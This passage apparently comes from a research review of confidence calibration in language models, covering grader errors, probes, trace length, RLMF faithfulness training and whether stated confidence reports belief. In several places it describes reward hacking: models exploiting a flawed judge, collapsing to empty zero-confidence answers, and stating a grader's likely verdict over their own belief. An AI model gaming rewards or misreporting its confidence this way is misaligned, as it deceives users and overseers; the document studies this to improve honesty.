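Part of this damage would occur even with constant error rates, which pull every AUROC towards 0.5. With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and half of the answers right, a true AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.78, while 0.6 becomes 0.57. Better measures lose more but keep their rank. The order changes only if the grader's errors are related to the confidence scores, or if the sample is small enough for chance to matter. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) identifies response length as one such link. If a confidence measure and a grader both depend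 on length, they can agree for reasons unrelated to correctness.

That paper recommends model judges for evaluation because they agree better with people. This is consistent with Cai and colleagues' finding that a model judge was a poor training reward. A judge with rare but exploitable errors can do well in evaluation, where the set of answers is fixed, but badly in training, which keeps changing the answers in whatever direction the judge rewards.

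A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two language models may both wrongly accept the same confident explanation, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's error rates on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training. They also recommend naming the evaluation grader separately from the training grader.

A human audit can supply those error rates if it samples both accepted and rejected answers, since checking only the accepted ones would miss right answers that the grader rejected. The audit should also cover each level of stated confidence, because a grader's errors may be concentrated among the answers the model is most sure of. Human graders sometimes disagree too. In Ilia and Aziz's study, agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for two people grading TriviaQA answers and 0.75 for ambiguous questions.

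## Whether trained confidence reports what the model believes

A model can be well calibrated without reporting anything about itself, because even a perfect grader checks answers rather than beliefs. Calibration is a property of many answers together, while honesty here means that a single report matches the state of the model that makes it.

### Calibrated but not self-reporting

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about capital cities and 100 about birth years. In training it got 95% of the capitals and 40% of the birth years right, and those rates still hold. If it identifies each question's type and reports that type's past success rate as its confidence, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.81, which is higher than RLCR's on HotpotQA. But these confidences don't depend on the model's answers, so anyone with a table of the two success rates could produce them.

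A model can also report its own confidence accurately and still be badly miscalibrated, for example if it would give the same wrong birth year 97 times in a hundred and states 97% confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) calls a match between stated confidence and accuracy "factual calibration", and a match between stated confidence and the model's own confidence "faithful calibration".

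Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so researchers use stand-ins, such as how often the model repeats an answer when sampled again or what a probe can read from its activations. These two measures can disagree, for example when a model always gives the same wrong answer but the probe's output suggests that the answer may be wrong.

A model can be perfectly calibrated while giving worthless answers. Damani and colleagues took a model trained on correctness and continued training its whole response on the Brier score alone. It began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy and ECE were both zero. The model accurately reported its confidence in the answers it gave, but it had stopped giving its best guesses.

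Training with a correctness reward plus the log score produced the same collapse in a toy task, where the model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next one. It gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time, while a model trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score got 59.5% right and showed no sign of collapse.

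### Confidence in competing answers

A model that gives 70% confidence to each of two mutually exclusive answers is inconsistent, because the total shouldn't exceed 100%. Damani and colleagues checked for this by sampling several responses to each question, averaging the confidence for each distinct answer, and adding up the averages. If three samples give answer A at 50%, 60% and 70%, and a fourth gives answer B at 30%, the averages are 60% and 30%, for a total of 90%.

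On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals cluster around 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they exceed 100%, though by less than those of the model trained on correctness alone. The model with the table of success rates would pass this test if it always gave the same birth year, but would fail if it gave three different years at 40% confidence each, because the total would be 120%.

Neither result is conclusive for a single question. Each response follows its own reasoning and may rest on different evidence, so honest confidence reports can add up to more than 100%. A total near 100% can also be a learned pattern, as it was for the three-answer model in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*.

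Untrained models fail in a similar way. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had Qwen3-8B separately judge ten claims for each question. The model's confidence in the ten claims often added up to more than 100%, even on questions it answered correctly, and the total was higher on average on questions it got wrong. The paper attributes this to suggestibility, the tendency of a model that knows little to accept whatever claim it sees.

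Another measurement by Damani and colleagues tests more directly whether the model reports only a success rate for each type of question. A model that did so would state the same confidence whatever solution it had written. They sampled 16 complete responses to each question and, separately, 16 analyses of one fixed solution. The RLCR-trained model's confidence varied noticeably more across the complete responses, so it depends partly on the particular solution. This doesn't show that better solutions got higher confidence.

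### Whether confidence depends on the reasoning

RLCR's written analyses helped small classifiers judge answers but did not help a 7-billion-parameter one. This result shows what a reader can learn from an analysis, not whether the model used it to set its confidence. The model could ignore an analysis that helps a classifier, or rely on one that a large classifier doesn't need. Testing this requires changing the analysis and checking whether the stated confidence changes.

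Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, did this with models that answer questions about images. They compared Qwen3-VL-4B with VL-Calibration-4B, a version other researchers trained to state separate confidences for what it sees and for its reasoning. Yang and colleagues replaced one part of a response and measured how far the distribution of stated confidence moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of cases in which it moved by 0.1 or less.

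| Part replaced | Before confidence training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Confidence training seems to have made the model's stated confidence depend less on its response. Some of this effect may come from the measure, though, which for the trained model averages the changes in its two confidences. If a new description of the image changed the visual confidence by 0.18 and left the other unchanged, as it arguably should, the average would be 0.09 and the case would count as insensitive.

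They also hid parts of the response from each model while it stated its confidence. Both models became modestly less confident as more of the response was hidden, up to three-quarters of it, but their confidence rose again when all of it was hidden. The models may then have fallen back on a default confidence level for that kind of question.

Yang and colleagues measured confidence just before each sign of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", and again after the sentence containing it. The two values were within two points in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one. The trained model's confidence changed more often, but it didn't systematically fall. Confidence shouldn't always fall, since rechecking can also fix a mistake, but a model that ends with a wrong answer after many such corrections shouldn't remain highly confident.

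Evidence from a text-only model is more favourable. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment that corrupted Gemma 3 27B's internal record of answers it had been sure of, then restored the original activations at single positions. Restoring them just after the answer brought back part of the lost confidence, while restoring them one position later brought back almost none. This suggests that the model partly evaluates its answer right after writing it, then retrieves the result when it states a confidence. The recovery was incomplete, so other mechanisms probably contribute.

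### Length as a surface cue

A model could also base its confidence on how much it has written, because it tends to write more when it is failing. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong answer had 1.33 to 4.79 times as much reasoning as the median right one on four benchmarks. The lengths overlap too much to show whether a particular answer is right.

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on ten datasets. The AUROC of trace length was within two or three points of that of stated confidence. Much of the signal in trace length seems to come from words such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the model could easily have continued differently. For one model, counting a single well-chosen word on each dataset worked almost as well as measuring length.

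Stated confidence contains information that the length of the reasoning doesn't. The two were only loosely correlated, and their sum, after rescaling, was a better measure than either alone in 110 of 120 comparisons on the larger models. Stated confidence could still be partly based on length. One could test this by lengthening the reasoning without adding information, while keeping the question and answer the same. *U-Space* applies this intervention to other measures of uncertainty.

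Reinforcement learning without a confidence reward can also make stated confidence less informative while making length more informative. When Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on mathematics, using GRPO, the average AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.56, while that of length rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Length remained informative when they removed GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers.

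Length would be a poor basis for confidence on new subjects. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found AUROCs for length of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500 in eight models, some of which were not trained to reason. Outside that domain, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight.

### What probes find

If a probe separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does, the stated confidence leaves out information in the model's activations. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) for the probe is weaker evidence of this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.044 for a probe on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model and 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model stated at 93% were right only 70% of the time.

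The probe and the stated probabilities both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe ranked the forecasts no better. Recalibrating the stated probabilities would remove most of the difference in calibration. The results on these questions therefore give little support to the title's claim that forecasters know something they don't say. On questions from two unfamiliar news sources, the probe stayed better calibrated than the stated probabilities, whose AUROC dropped to 0.59 on one of the sources.

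In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), relabelling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of several models' stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032. The relabelled confidence also helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for its token probabilities. One would expect this if the stated number and the decision to abstain draw on the same internal assessment.

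Some information about how likely a model is to be right is present in its activations before anyone asks for a confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations, recorded while the model was only answering questions, could predict how often it got each question right across repeated samples.

The gap between a model's beliefs and its stated confidence can be wider when the error is in the intermediate steps rather than the answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied models continuing a computation from corrupted input. Probes could detect the corruption, but stated confidence behaved like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible.

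A probe can supply the confidence that a model learns to state. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe scores a reasoning model's responses, and its score replaces the confidence that the model wrote. A judge keeps the responses whose wording still fits the new number, and a base model from the same family learns to imitate them. This ties stated confidence to an internal signal more directly than a scoring rule does, but a probe trained on graded answers also learns the grader's mistakes.

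Confidence training may do something similar without a probe. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that, after such training, a model expressed low confidence instead of high confidence in most of its wrong answers. Its internal states as it wrote its confidence also progressed more smoothly from low to high. The paper concludes that the signal was already in the model and that training improved a late step that turns it into words.

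### Knowledge that only the model has

A probe can succeed by recognising hard questions, which requires no self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter test, in which a model with access to its own state should describe that state better than another model with the same outside information.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied this standard to correctness. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over all questions, the best probe on another model's activations did about as well as the probe on the model's own in most comparisons. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that predicted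 one model's success also predicted the other's.

They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage on mathematics questions. Whether a model remembers a fact depends on what that model learned, whereas any capable reader may be able to judge how hard a mathematics problem is.

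*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no systematic advantage across five models in predicting the correctness of their own answers, but it didn't isolate the questions on which the models differed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage in a different task. A model's explanations of its answers predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This shows that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour, but they may not know whether their answers are right.

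These advantages are small compared with what other models can predict. The separate classifiers that Damani and colleagues trained ranked HotpotQA answers almost as well as RLCR did, and mathematics answers better. A model therefore doesn't need special access to itself to achieve such scores.

### New subjects and new payoffs

If training taught a model to use information about its own state, the skill should carry over to new subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. They read the prediction from a probe trained together with the model rather than from the model's written output. They tested the models on topics absent from the training set.

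They compared these predictions with the models' accuracy and consistency. Consistency is one minus the entropy of the answer probabilities, with the entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a model gives a probability of 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

Training raised the average correlation with accuracy on new topics from 0.04 to 0.73, though the 0.04 is for confidence that the untrained models wrote, so the format changed as well. On medical questions, however, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

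The models' confidence began to track the consistency of their answers early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. It began to track accuracy later, and mostly on data similar to the training data. Yax and colleagues conclude that calibration training may not teach models to detect their confident errors. A more favourable description of the same result is that, if repeated answers measure belief, the models reported their beliefs fairly well on subjects far from the training data, but some of those beliefs were wrong.

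If a model's stated confidence reports its own state, it should also be useful under a payoff that the model didn't train on. Damani and colleagues came closest to testing this with a baseline trained on rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC 0.61. Both were slightly better than after training on correctness alone, but its calibration was much worse than RLCR's. Learning when to answer at one threshold carried over only weakly to stating a probability.

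### Training on faithfulness

Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) directly rewards a model for stating confidence that matches its internal confidence. The model writes a confidence after every sentence. Liu and colleagues estimate its internal confidence in that sentence from how consistently its samples agree, and count the sentence as faithful if the two numbers are close. RLMF also rewards correctness, factual calibration and format.

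The metacognitive part concerns a second judgement. The model predicts what share F of its sentences will be faithful, and the accuracy of that prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

If a response is more faithful than the group's average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If 80% of the sentences are faithful, a prediction of 90% gives a multiplier of 1.99, and a prediction of 30% gives 1.75. Even a poor self-assessment gets most of the increase, so RLMF also gives faithfulness more weight than ordinary reinforcement learning does. A comparison between the two can't separate the effect of this extra weight from the effect of better self-assessment.

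Liu and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA, choosing those on which it had rated its own faithfulness highest and lowest. They tested it on ten datasets. In the table, faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the Brier loss compares the agreement among samples with whether the answer is correct.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
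| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Without the multiplier | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The reported gain of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning is the difference between the last two Qwen rows. The gain for Llama was 9%. Without the multiplier, Qwen's faithfulness rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA but fell on several other datasets, so the multiplier seems to have mattered most for transfer. GPT-5, with a prompt designed to elicit faithful wording, scored 0.61.

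Faithfulness can also improve while factual calibration gets worse. For Llama, the multiplier raised faithfulness but worsened the Brier loss. Liu and colleagues regard some tension between the two as inherent. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful by this measure. As with other agreement rewards, a model could earn more reward just by making its samples agree, and the rewards for correctness and factual calibration have to prevent that.

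The choice of training questions also mattered. When Liu and colleagues picked them at random, Qwen's faithfulness still reached 0.76, but its accuracy fell to 23%. Its Brier loss of 0.18 was the lowest of all the Qwen models, but it would have scored the same by stating 23% confidence in every answer.

In its 2025 work on training models to confess, OpenAI rewarded the confession separately from the answer, so admitting a fault did not reduce the model's reward for the task. But if a grader scores the confession, the model does best by admitting the faults that the grader would recognise, which may not be all the faults the model could identify.

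### Self-knowledge or prediction of the grader

Training with a proper reward for confidence may teach a model to use knowledge of itself, or to predict the grader's verdict from any cue that helps. Both strategies earn more reward as the stated confidence becomes a better forecast of the verdict, so a rising reward isn't evidence of which one the model learned.

Factual questions provide the best support for the self-knowledge reading, because a model's own activations there contain information that other models' activations lack. Gemma's confidence came partly from its evaluation of its own answer, and RLCR's confidence changes with the solution, which also support this reading. The other reading fits mathematics, where other models predict a model's success equally well. It also fits the findings that the image models' confidence hardly depended on what they had written and that confidence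 did not track accuracy beyond familiar topics.

A model's stated confidence can both report its belief and predict the grader's verdict, because self-knowledge can be one of the cues the model uses to make that prediction. The two readings imply different confidence levels when the model can recognise an answer as false but knows that the grader tends to accept it. A model reporting its belief would state low confidence, while the reward favours stating the chance of acceptance. In that case, self-knowledge would help the model exploit the grader but wouldn't make the model more honest.

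One could test whether trained confidence reports what the model believes by training a model's confidence with a deliberately flawed grader and fitting a probe to the true grades. If the probe identified the false answers while the stated confidence followed the flawed grader, the model would be predicting the grader's verdicts despite having the information to report which answers were false. Egashira and colleagues built flawed graders that would suit this test.
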